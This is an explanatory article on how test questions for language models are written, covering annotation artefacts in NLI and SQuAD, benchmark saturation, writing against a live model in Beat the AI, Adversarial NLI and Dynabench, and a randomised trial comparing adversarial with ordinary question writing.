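# Using language models to help people write harder test questions for language models

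## How test questions for language models are written, and where a model can help

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, each with an answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct, and a rule for scoring. A question with its correct answer is called an item. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models and track their progress. A language model is a program that learns to process and produce text from a very large collection of it. Many benchmarks also come with a larger set of similar questions for training models.

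In the second half of the 2010s, researchers usually used crowdsourcing to get large numbers of items. In crowdsourcing, researchers post a short writing task on an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and crowdworkers complete it for a small payment. An annotator is anyone who writes, revises or labels items, whether a crowdworker or an expert. In unaided annotation, the annotator has instructions, a few examples and a text to write about, but no model that gives feedback, suggestions or drafts.

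### Two tasks and their standard datasets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a crowdsourced dataset. In the premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails the first hypothesis, that there are at least three people on the dock. The second hypothesis, that the woman is selling the sticks to help support her family, is neutral because the premise leaves her reason open. The third, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks," contradicts the premise.

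The sentences come from SNLI, the Stanford corpus introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). SNLI's premises are all image captions. Its successor, MultiNLI, became the standard dataset for the task. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how it was made. Its premises came from ten kinds of English, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. For each premise, 387 crowdworkers were asked to write three sentences: one definitely correct (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). This produced 433,000 pairs. For the test items, four other workers each chose a label without knowing the writer's, and the majority of the five votes became the official answer. For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian"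 was paired with a hypothesis about enjoying cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the four checkers labeled it neutral and one labeled it entailment, so the official answer remained neutral.

In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question, and answers by marking a span of words in the passage. One passage in SQuAD, the standard dataset for this task, describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 such items on 536 Wikipedia articles. They encouraged crowdworkers to ask hard questions in their own words, and disabled copying and pasting from the passage to discourage them from reusing its wording.

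An NLI answer is right or wrong, but a marked span can be nearly right, so SQuAD has two scores. Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer:

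F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough". After the rule drops "the", the reference has four words and the answer has two, both of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several references, the highest score counts. The dataset's F1 is the average over all questions.

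The monsoon pair is an actual case of two human readers giving different answers. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when Rajpurkar and colleagues tested them on SQuAD. Mismatches occurred mostly because people differed in how much text they included in their answers.

### Annotation artefacts

Anyone who reads only the last hypothesis about the bamboo seller can make a fair guess at its label, because it contains "not". A crowdworker who needs a false sentence can write one quickly by negating the premise. Gururangan and colleagues measured how much such habits reveal about the label, using what is now called a hypothesis-only test. They trained fastText, a simple text classifier that looks at single words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. There is no inference to make without a premise, so the classifier should get only about one in three labels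 right if the hypotheses contain no such clues.

It reached 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%. Hypotheses containing negation were more likely to be contradictions. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones tended to add a purpose or a cause, as the one about the bamboo seller's family does. Accidental patterns like these, which let a model guess the answer without doing the task, are called annotation artefacts.

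Artefacts distort what the total score means, even though they don't make any single item wrong. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items that it got wrong, and ran three leading models of the time on both parts. The best model scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some of that drop may be because the second group is also harder in other ways. The artefacts also last as long as the dataset does. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the words that give away SNLI's contradictions.

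Pay is one likely reason that workers rely on formulas. Projects commonly pay by the item. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, paid $0.40 for each hypothesis about a news sentence and $0.30 for each one about a Wikipedia sentence, aiming for about $15 an hour. At a fixed price per sentence, a worker with a reliable formula finishes sooner and earns more per hour than one who thinks up each sentence from scratch. SQuAD paid $9 an hour, but it asked for up to five questions in about four minutes, and having only about 48 seconds for each of five questions also encourages workers to use a formula.

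Gururangan and colleagues offered speed only as a possible explanation. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, came closer to testing it by logging the working time and keystrokes of 73 crowdworkers who wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. Questions from writers who showed signs of taking shortcuts, such as spending little time, writing little or repeating a construction, were easier for models that saw only part of the input. This is a correlation across writers, so it does not show what the same people would have written under another pay scheme.

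Better pay would not remove every formula, because some come from the researchers' own sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions that crowdworkers received for 14 benchmarks. On average, 73% of a benchmark's sample items followed one pattern, and about 61% of the items the crowdworkers wrote followed it too. In one benchmark, every sample question about the length of an event used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions collected. When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two benchmarks again without showing any samples, the pattern became much rarer, which is good evidence that the samples had caused it.

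The problem is worse when only a few people write the questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that 380 people wrote the 402,517 items in MultiNLI, an average of more than a thousand each. In OpenBookQA, a much smaller set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the items. A model trained on OpenBookQA was up to 23 points less accurate on questions by people whose work was not in its training data. The effect was far weaker in MultiNLI.

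### Saturation

A benchmark is useful only while models still get a fair number of its questions wrong. Once the leading models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated, and the differences between their scores are too small to rank them.

Scores on SQuAD rose quickly. Rajpurkar and colleagues' best model had an F1 of 51.0% when they released the dataset in June 2016. Within four months another team had reached 70.3%, and shortly afterwards *NewsQA* (2016), the paper on a rival dataset, put the best published model at 77.8%. *NewsQA* also measured human F1 on SQuAD, using its own method, and got only 80.7%, so by its figures the gap between models and people had nearly closed within months. The makers of GLUE, a bundle of language tests that includes MultiNLI, thought it was beyond the methods of the day, but models saturated it within a year, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo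 and colleagues, 2021).

Newer benchmarks have fared little better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 of them and found nearly half saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Expert-curated benchmarks were less prone to saturation, but keeping the test items private made no difference. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) uses a looser definition, a score of at least 80% by any model, and finds that 27 of 52 reasoning benchmarks meet it. Of the rest, 60% dated from 2025, which is a reason not to read too much into a low first score.

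The highest meaningful score on a test can also be well below 100%. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 MultiNLI items on which Llama 3.1 405B's answers had been marked wrong, and found that every item left some room for interpretation. On such items, a higher score may mean only that a model has learned to predict the label most annotators chose.

### Four places for a model

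Researchers who want harder and less repetitive items could stop having people write them. Vania and colleagues paired existing sentences automatically and paid crowdworkers only to label the pairs, which produced about twice as many items for the same money. But models trained on the items people wrote did better. The alternative is to keep people involved in the writing and add a model, which can help in four places.

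| The model's role | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A text and a person's draft item | The model's answer settles whether the draft has beaten it; other people check that the item is valid | Valid items that the model got wrong |
| Assistant | A text and the model's suggested question | The annotator, who accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion | Items by a person and a model together |
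| Author | Sample items or instructions for the model | Reviewers, who label, revise or discard the drafts | Items mostly in the model's words, with people's labels |
| Filter | A finished pool of items | The model's answers, under a rule that researchers set | A smaller pool without the items the model got right |

In an arrangement known as a model in the loop, an opponent model answers each item while the annotator is still working, so the annotator sees at once whether the model has failed and can try again. Dynabench, the web platform that Kiela and colleagues built, works this way. For extractive questions, someone must also decide how different the model's answer must be from the annotator's for the model to count as fooled. Dynabench uses F1 to measure how much the two answers overlap. In the monsoon example, the model would count as right with an F1 cut-off of 0.5 but as fooled with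 one of 0.8.

A model used as an assistant, or generator in the loop, helps the person write questions rather than acting as an adversary. Generative annotation assistants, for example, propose questions about a passage as the annotator works. The annotator makes the final decision, but may come to accept whatever the model suggests first.

A language model can draft test questions for people to edit. In *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), a model drafted natural language inference (NLI) items, and crowdworkers revised and labelled them. The argument for dividing the work this way is that people reliably write correct items but struggle to write thousands of varied ones. But models also fall back on formulas. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), three models wrote items from the instructions that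 SNLI's crowdworkers had received. Classifiers given only the hypothesis scored between 86% and 96% on the models' items, against 72% on the human ones. One of the models, GPT-4, used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

Adversarial filtering comes last, after the questions are written, and removes the items that a chosen model answers correctly. It uses the same signal as a model acting as the writer's opponent, but too late for any writer to learn from it, and it can only select from existing items. Gururangan and colleagues warned that it can also introduce new artefacts. If a filter removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mainly in entailed and neutral items and becomes a clue to those labels.

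These roles can be combined, as in WANLI, which filters the model's drafts before humans review them. *HypoNLI* (2020) names filtering and repeated rounds of annotation as remedies for artefacts, but adds that both make data collection slower and more expensive.

### Harder, more varied, more inventive

The claim that a model "improves" the writing of test questions can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

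A low model score is not enough to show that questions are harder, because a model also fails on questions that are ambiguous or labelled with the wrong answer. People have to be able to answer them. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared people with models on questions whose answer every checker agreed on. In its randomised trial, the gap between people and a model was 13.9 points on questions from writers whom experts had trained and graded, and 7.0 points on questions from writers without that training.

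Variety is a property of a whole collection of questions, and researchers look for it in the range of words, sentence forms or kinds of reasoning. A collection can be hard without being varied. For example, a thousand questions that exploit the same weakness in one model are hard for that model but nearly identical to each other.

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021), people wrote natural language inference (NLI) items in weekly rounds. Between rounds, linguists banned words that gave labels away and offered the writers small bonuses for harder constructions. Models scored about 5 points lower on the resulting items, and the vocabulary became more varied in later rounds. But models trained on these harder, more varied items did no better on out-of-domain tests, which come from a different source or method of writing than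 the training data.

Test items alone cannot show whether their writers have become more inventive. Nangia and colleagues had graders rate how creative each question was, separately from how closely one had to read the passage to answer it, but these ratings describe only the question. A project can make its collection more varied by hiring more people, even if none of them is more original than before. A writer can also submit a clever item by taking a clever suggestion from a model. To learn whether writers' own ideas have changed, one would have to know which parts came from them, and preferably see what the same people write after they stop using the model.

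## Writing questions against a live model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write SQuAD-style extractive questions about Wikipedia passages while a model tried to answer them. A question counted only if the model got it wrong. Researchers now call the resulting 36,000 questions AdversarialQA.

### The protocol

Each question went through the same steps:

1. The worker reads a passage and types a question about it.
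2. The worker highlights the words in the passage that answer the question.
3. The model receives the passage and the question, without the worker's answer, and marks a span of its own.
4. The software computes the word-overlap F1 between the two spans. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again. Otherwise the worker wins and the question goes forward.
5. For questions in the validation and test sets, three other people read the passage and answer the question. It stays if at least one of them gives a matching answer.

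Bartolo and colleagues chose the 40% cut-off after some initial trials because they did not want workers to win just because the model marked a slightly different span. If the worker marks "New York" and the model marks "New York City", F1 is 0.8 and the model rightly wins. But the low cut-off also lets the model win with some wrong answers. If the right answer is "north of the river" and the model marks "south of the river", the two spans share most of their words, so the model wins and the worker has to give up a good question.

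Each task paid $2.00 and asked for up to five winning questions. Workers first had to pass a training exercise, which the researchers marked by hand. The researchers then kept checking samples of each worker's output, about 11 tasks for someone who had done 100 and 16 for someone who had done 1,000. If a worker's success rate in these checks fell below 80%, the researchers threw out everything that worker had written. The 30,000 training questions were not checked by three readers, so they probably contain more bad items than the test questions.

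### Stronger opponents

Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure three times, each time against a different model, and collected 12,000 questions per run. The models were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD. BiDAF was a reading-comprehension model from 2017. BERT and RoBERTa were newer, and they were stronger because they had learned from large amounts of general text before training on questions.

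| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| How often workers beat it | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Mean time per task | 552 s | 722 s | 686 s |
| Questions that passed the three-reader check | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

People with no special expertise beat even RoBERTa, which was nearly perfect on SQuAD, 44% of the time. But workers writing against a model took between nine and twelve minutes for five questions, while SQuAD's workers had about four. The fee stayed the same, so average pay fell from about $13 an hour against BiDAF to about $10 against BERT.

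The last two rows make the result harder to interpret. As the opponent model improved, more questions failed the check and people scored lower on those they answered. The questions therefore became harder for people too, perhaps partly because they were vaguer. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate hard questions from poor ones. Human F1 was 86.8% on SQuAD, but that figure is not directly comparable because SQuAD questions often have several reference answers and these have only one.

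The gap between people and models is more informative than either score alone. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa reached 74.1% on the questions written against BiDAF, about 4 points below people. Those questions therefore left little room to measure further progress by the time the study came out. On the questions written against RoBERTa, the best model after the same training was BERT, which scored 54.2%, almost 20 points below people.

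### How the questions changed

On average, SQuAD questions share a run of three words with their passage, while the questions written against a model shared a run of between 2.0 and 2.2. This was partly because the writing page told workers to avoid the paragraph's words. Questions stayed about ten words long, but the average answer grew from 2.6 words to as many as 3.2. Fewer answers were dates, names or numbers, which are easy for a model that has learned to answer "when" with the nearest date.

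Bartolo and colleagues also labelled 100 questions from each set by what a reader has to do to answer them. The passage states the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for 8% of those written with BiDAF as the opponent. More of these paraphrase the passage, and more need outside knowledge or multi-hop inference, which means combining facts from different places. Multi-hop questions became more common as the opponent got stronger.

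The model's weaknesses also affected which questions people wrote. Comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, made up 11% of the sample written against BiDAF, but only 1% of the sample written against BERT and 3% of the sample written against RoBERTa. BiDAF was much worse at such questions than the other two. Workers paid per question still have reason to reuse a formula, as long as it fools the model, so the collection fills up with the kinds of questions the current model is bad at.

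This may be why training on the new questions had mixed results. RoBERTa scored 82.8% on SQuAD's ordinary questions after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, 80.0% after training on 10,000 written against BiDAF, and 72.1% after training on 10,000 written against RoBERTa. The order reversed on the hardest test set, where RoBERTa scored 22.1% after training on SQuAD and 41.0% after training on the questions written against RoBERTa. When Bartolo and colleagues added the new questions to the whole of SQuAD, the loss on ordinary questions disappeared. These figures cannot isolate the effect of writing against a model, because SQuAD's questions came from other workers, years earlier and under other rules. Later randomised comparisons with unaided writing tried to isolate that effect.

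### Retraining the opponent

For each question in AdversarialQA, a particular copy of a model had given a wrong answer. Training involves chance because some of the numbers inside a model start at random values and the training examples are presented in a random order. Two copies trained on the same data will therefore perform about equally well overall but make somewhat different mistakes. To account for this, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only these random elements, and tested the new copies on the questions that the original had answered incorrectly.

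The original BERT had an exact-match score of zero on these questions by construction. Retraining did not improve the models, but the retrained copies of BERT averaged 19.7% on the validation questions and 18.9% on the test questions. The test figure was 16.1% for RoBERTa and 11.6% for BiDAF.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of a model's possible copies can answer a certain kind of question. Each such question then has a 30% chance of beating the copy used during writing. If a worker writes five of them, and each outcome is independent, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Only the winning question goes into the dataset, where it looks like one the model cannot answer, although most copies would get it right. Allowing more retries will produce more of these lucky wins.

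Chance explains a minority of the "hard" questions in AdversarialQA. Retrained BERTs still missed about four in five of them, whereas BERT gets 82.7% of SQuAD exactly right. Chance matters more when measuring progress. BERT's F1 on the test questions written against it rose from 5.3% to 47.9% after it was trained on the training questions written against it. Less than half of that gain can be credited to the new training questions, because copies retrained without them averaged 29.4%. Keeping the questions that a model got wrong also puts that model at a disadvantage in any ranking based on them, a problem that filtered datasets share.

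Bartolo and colleagues suggest writing questions against several models at once, so that which questions are kept doesn't depend on the chance quirks of any one trained copy. Another group had already done this for natural language inference.

### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, wanted a benchmark that would stay difficult as models improved. They collected it in three rounds. Between rounds, they used what the workers had just written to train a new model for the workers to try to fool. This is an example of dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC). If the new model has learned from its predecessor's mistakes, the workers have to find different ones.

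Each worker received a premise and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but led the model to choose another. The premises were short passages rather than SNLI's one-line captions. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model gave to each label. This is more useful than seeing only whether the model was right, because the writer can tell when an idea is close to working. Workers had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Those who fooled the model also wrote down why they thought it had failed.

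In one premise, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This statement follows from the premise, but the model answered "neutral". The worker guessed that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain.

Two other people then labelled each item that had fooled the model. If either disagreed with the writer, a third person voted, and Nie and colleagues discarded items that remained in dispute. Only confirmed model errors went into the test sets. The training set also includes the many attempts that the model got right, which nobody checked, so it is less adversarial than the dataset's name suggests.

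| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | One BERT model | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| What it had trained on | SNLI and MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of the premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to guides |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
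| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors that other people confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean attempts per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3, the software picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each turn, to stop workers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. Workers succeeded less often than in round 1 and needed almost twice as many attempts. Error rates rose slightly in round 3, but only because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia premises, the confirmed error rate fell again, to 6.9%.

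Across the three rounds, readers confirmed the writer's label for only about half of the model's apparent errors. In the other cases, the model may have been right. Without this check, half of the test set would have been doubtful items, and a good model would have lost marks on them.

Models did badly on the finished Adversarial NLI test sets, where guessing gives 33%. RoBERTa scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI, but 73.8% on round 1 of Adversarial NLI, 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3, even after training on all three rounds along with SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. XLNet did best, with 55.1% across all rounds. In 2020, the much larger GPT-3 was barely above chance.

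These scores come from the first models that researchers tried on the benchmark. They don't indicate how hard the benchmark is for 2026 models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.

In hypothesis-only tests on the new items, a model that had learned the giveaway words in SNLI and MultiNLI scored about 33% on round 1 and slightly less on the later rounds, so the old clues no longer worked. But a model that had also trained on the hypotheses in Adversarial NLI got 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds without seeing a premise, so the workers had evidently left new artefacts. In rounds 2 and 3, the full RoBERTa model scored less than 3 points higher with the premise than without it. Nie and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of how difficult the items are, but it also means that many of RoBERTa's correct answers on those rounds may have come from clues in the wording.

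Dependence on individual writers was less of a problem. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers for the test set, so that models could not learn their habits from the training data. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these workers' items and 53.7% on the whole test set. This 4-point difference is small compared with the gap of up to 23 points that Geva and colleagues found in OpenBookQA.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, studied how the workers had fooled the models. A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 items in the development set with the kinds of reasoning they require. Numbers, often dates or ages, were involved in 40.8% of the items in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. Williams and colleagues suggest that the small drop in round 2 happened because the models had learned to handle numbers and the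 workers had moved on. The larger drop in round 3 is more simply explained by the source texts. About 40% of the items based on Wikipedia involved numbers, since its articles tend to open with dates, compared with only 3.5% of those based on fiction.

### Items that need outside knowledge

Nie and colleagues examined 500 development items from each round and estimated that, on average, 58% of them depended on reasoning from outside knowledge or additional facts. One item required knowing that Rwanda has no coast. This looks like a flaw if the task is to decide what follows from a premise, because a model could reason perfectly and still fail because it didn't know some geography.

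The 58% overstates the problem. Williams and colleagues tagged the items more fully and put a similar share, 58% to 64% depending on the round, under "reasoning". But that category also includes judgements of plausibility and relations such as October being part of autumn. Items that depended on outside facts in the strict sense made up 19% of round 1 and about a quarter of rounds 2 and 3.

About half of the "reasoning" items have the label "neutral", and many of these depend more on avoiding unsupported assumptions than on knowledge. One premise describes an Indian politician whose younger brother was a well-known novelist. The hypothesis calls the brother a novelist and a politician. This is believable, since politics often runs in families, and the model answered "entailment". The correct answer is "neutral" because the premise doesn't say whether the brother was a politician.

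Any test about ordinary language must rely on some shared knowledge, because nobody writes down everything a reader needs to know. The MultiNLI item from the previous section, about the lacto-vegetarian who enjoys cheese, makes no sense to a reader who does not know what lacto-vegetarians eat. A model that could reason only from the text would be of little use.

An item is faulty if its correct label changes over time. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that it "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is entailment, which was right in 2019. By 2026 the films were 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses the current date will be marked wrong for a correct answer. Items that depend on obscure facts have a different problem, because a later model could do better on them just by recalling more facts, without drawing inferences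 any better, and the total score would not show the difference. The RoBERTa model from round 3 did worse on items that needed outside facts than on most other "reasoning" items.

### Dynabench

Both projects built their own software to connect writers to a model. In September 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench to make this kind of collection a permanent service. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argues that how easily people can fool a system measures its quality better than its score on a fixed test does.

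The site opened with four tasks in English. Adversarial NLI supplied the first three rounds of the inference task, and the *Beat the AI* questions became the first round of the question-answering task. The other two tasks were hate speech detection and sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Each new round was to begin with the best models available. For the fourth round of inference items, Kiela and colleagues used two models of different designs together, so that the items would not depend too closely on either.

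The sentiment task also included a small experiment on variety. Some workers had to invent a sentence that would fool the model, while others edited a sentence from a real review. The second group usually changed the sentence a good deal, and their results were more varied in language than the first group's.

For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers, because the judgements are difficult. After the first round, the analysts also made small edits to about half of their entries to reverse the correct label. These edits show a model which words matter and make it harder to succeed by reacting to a particular term. After four rounds, the retrained model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

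Dynabench reports how well people do against a model as the validated model error rate, or vMER:

vMER = model errors that other people have confirmed / all items written

In round 2 of Adversarial NLI, for example, the model disagreed with the writer on 16.6% of items, but people confirmed the model's error on only 8.1% of items, which is the vMER. The success rates of 44% to 59% in *Beat the AI* count wins before validation, so they are not vMERs.

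| Task | Rounds | Items | vMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The vMER depends on the writers as well as the model. It rises with the writers' skill, and Kiela and colleagues expected linguists to achieve much higher rates than crowdworkers. They also warn against comparing the vMER across tasks, because it depends on the writing page and the rules for retrying. A falling vMER only shows that a model has improved if the writers, texts and rules stay about the same.

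The Dynabench figure for natural language inference, 33.2%, is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Nie and colleagues reported an overall rate of 9.5% for the three rounds that provide nearly all of these items. The two papers must have counted errors or attempts differently, and the lower figure is safer because Nie and colleagues break it down by round.

### Incentives and objections

Adversarial projects reward people for writing difficult items. *Beat the AI* paid for sets of questions that beat the model. Adversarial NLI added a bonus to the standard rate for each confirmed model error and raised its payments as the rounds became harder. To attract volunteers as well, Dynabench publicly ranked the people who had fooled the models most and planned to add badges.

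Items written against a live model are still more expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and validating an item at about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.64 for MultiNLI and $0.50 for SNLI, and costs rise further as models become harder to fool. They argue that the expense is worthwhile if the benchmark lasts longer.

They also respond to several objections. Writers might target only the weaknesses of current models, so that models get worse at handling old adversarial questions as they improve on new ones. They recommend keeping all the old rounds and testing every model on them, along with ordinary test sets. Adversarial questions may also be unlike anything people would naturally write, so they recommend mixing in ordinary data. They concede that nobody can choose models for writers to work against that represent models that don't exist yet. The best available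 substitute is to use several different models that are already good at the task.

Open-ended answers were a more practical obstacle. The software has to decide within moments whether the model has failed. This is easy when the model chooses among three labels and manageable when it marks a span of text, but much harder when it writes a paragraph. Kiela and colleagues proposed turning such tasks into multiple choice or asking the annotator to judge the answer. With the second option, an annotator who earns a bonus for a model error also decides whether there was one, which makes validation by others more important.

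### Dynatask and later uses

Adding a task to Dynabench at first required months of programming. Facebook AI (2021) opened a simpler system called Dynatask to outside researchers in September 2021. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. A researcher submits a short proposal and, after approval, writes a configuration file that specifies the model's inputs and outputs and the rule for deciding whether the model is right. The rule can be an F1 cut-off, an exact match or the worker's own judgement. The system then creates the pages for writing and validating items. Researchers still have to find and pay their own workers.

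By 2022 the platform had 24 tasks, and 5,595 crowdworkers had contributed 559,229 items over 38 rounds of collection. It had also moved beyond English text, for instance to questions about images. Some users had no interest in adversarial writing, such as the organisers of a large translation competition, who used the site only to receive and rank models.

Facebook, by then called Meta, later stopped running the platform. Kiela and colleagues' original code repository now links to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for hardware benchmarks, which set up a working group to develop Dynabench further. MLCommons later announced that it had combined Dynabench and DataPerf, a project that compares datasets and methods for improving them, in a single group on data-centric research. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* still lists adversarial collection among the group's aims and Dynabench as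 its platform.

Later projects, however, have used Dynabench to rank models. The first BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters, took all its entries through Dynabench, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The organisers chose it because people could keep adding models to the ranking after the competition ended. BabyLM's 2026 leaderboard is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It is unclear whether anyone still uses Dynabench to write new questions against a live model.

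## Adversarial and ordinary writing compared in controlled experiments

Kiela and colleagues left open whether items written against a live model make better training data in general. Comparisons with older datasets cannot answer this, so researchers have to give similar writers the same passages and vary only whether they write against a model.

### A randomised trial with 741 writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups to write extractive questions. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a newer model with about the same accuracy), and the third wrote without a model. Each group wrote five questions about each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles.

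Writers in every group earned $0.75 per passage, or about $15 an hour. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so five such questions on a passage doubled their pay. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of the model and the bonus. As in *Beat the AI*, an answer counted as wrong if its F1 was below 40%. The trial took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced some 50,000 questions per group.

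A model in the loop can change a collection in two ways. People who are trying to fool a model may write differently all the time, even when they fail. Keeping only the questions that succeed then changes the collection again. To separate these effects, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. Suppose that two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT:

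- The "fooled" set takes those two questions.
- The "random" set takes any two of the same five, whether or not they fooled BERT.
- The "standard" set takes any two of the five questions that the group without a model wrote about the same passage.

A difference between the random and standard sets shows the effect of trying to fool BERT, and a difference between the fooled and random sets shows the effect of keeping only the questions that did. Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on each set, ten times each. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores. The fourth row averages its scores on 12 existing datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition that tested question-answering models on unfamiliar material.

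| RoBERTa tested on | Trained on fooled | Trained on random | Trained on standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| *Beat the AI* questions written against BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| *Beat the AI* questions written against BiDAF | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Average of the 12 MRQA datasets | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| DROP, one of the 12 | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |

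Training on adversarial data improved scores on adversarial tests. Kaushik and colleagues report that training on the fooled set rather than the standard set raised scores by 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points on the first three tests. The 9.3 seems to be an error, because the two scores differ by 10.2 points.

The result reversed on the 12 MRQA datasets, which include trivia, biomedical questions and school textbooks. RoBERTa did better on 11 of them after training on the standard set than after training on the fooled set. BERT did significantly better on nine after standard training, and by more than 10 points on six of those. On the biomedical questions, for example, BERT scored 35.1% after standard training and 23.5% after training on the fooled set.

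The exception for RoBERTa was DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic. DROP is itself an adversarial test, because its makers required crowdworkers to beat a model. The writers facing BERT also wrote more questions that needed numerical reasoning. In samples of 100 questions, 18 from their random set needed it, compared with 7 from the standard set.

Most of the drop on ordinary tests came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Training on questions written to fool BERT lowered RoBERTa's MRQA average by 1.3 points, and discarding the failed attempts lowered it by another 4.6. Discarding them also brought almost no gain on the adversarial tests, where a random set of attempts did about as well as the set that fooled BERT. A project that collects training data this way should therefore keep the valid questions that the model got right.

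One likely reason is that unclear questions also fool models. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and Kaushik and colleagues threw out a writer's work only if at least 20% of the checked questions were wrong. One question that fooled the model was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?" No single span of the passage clearly answers it.

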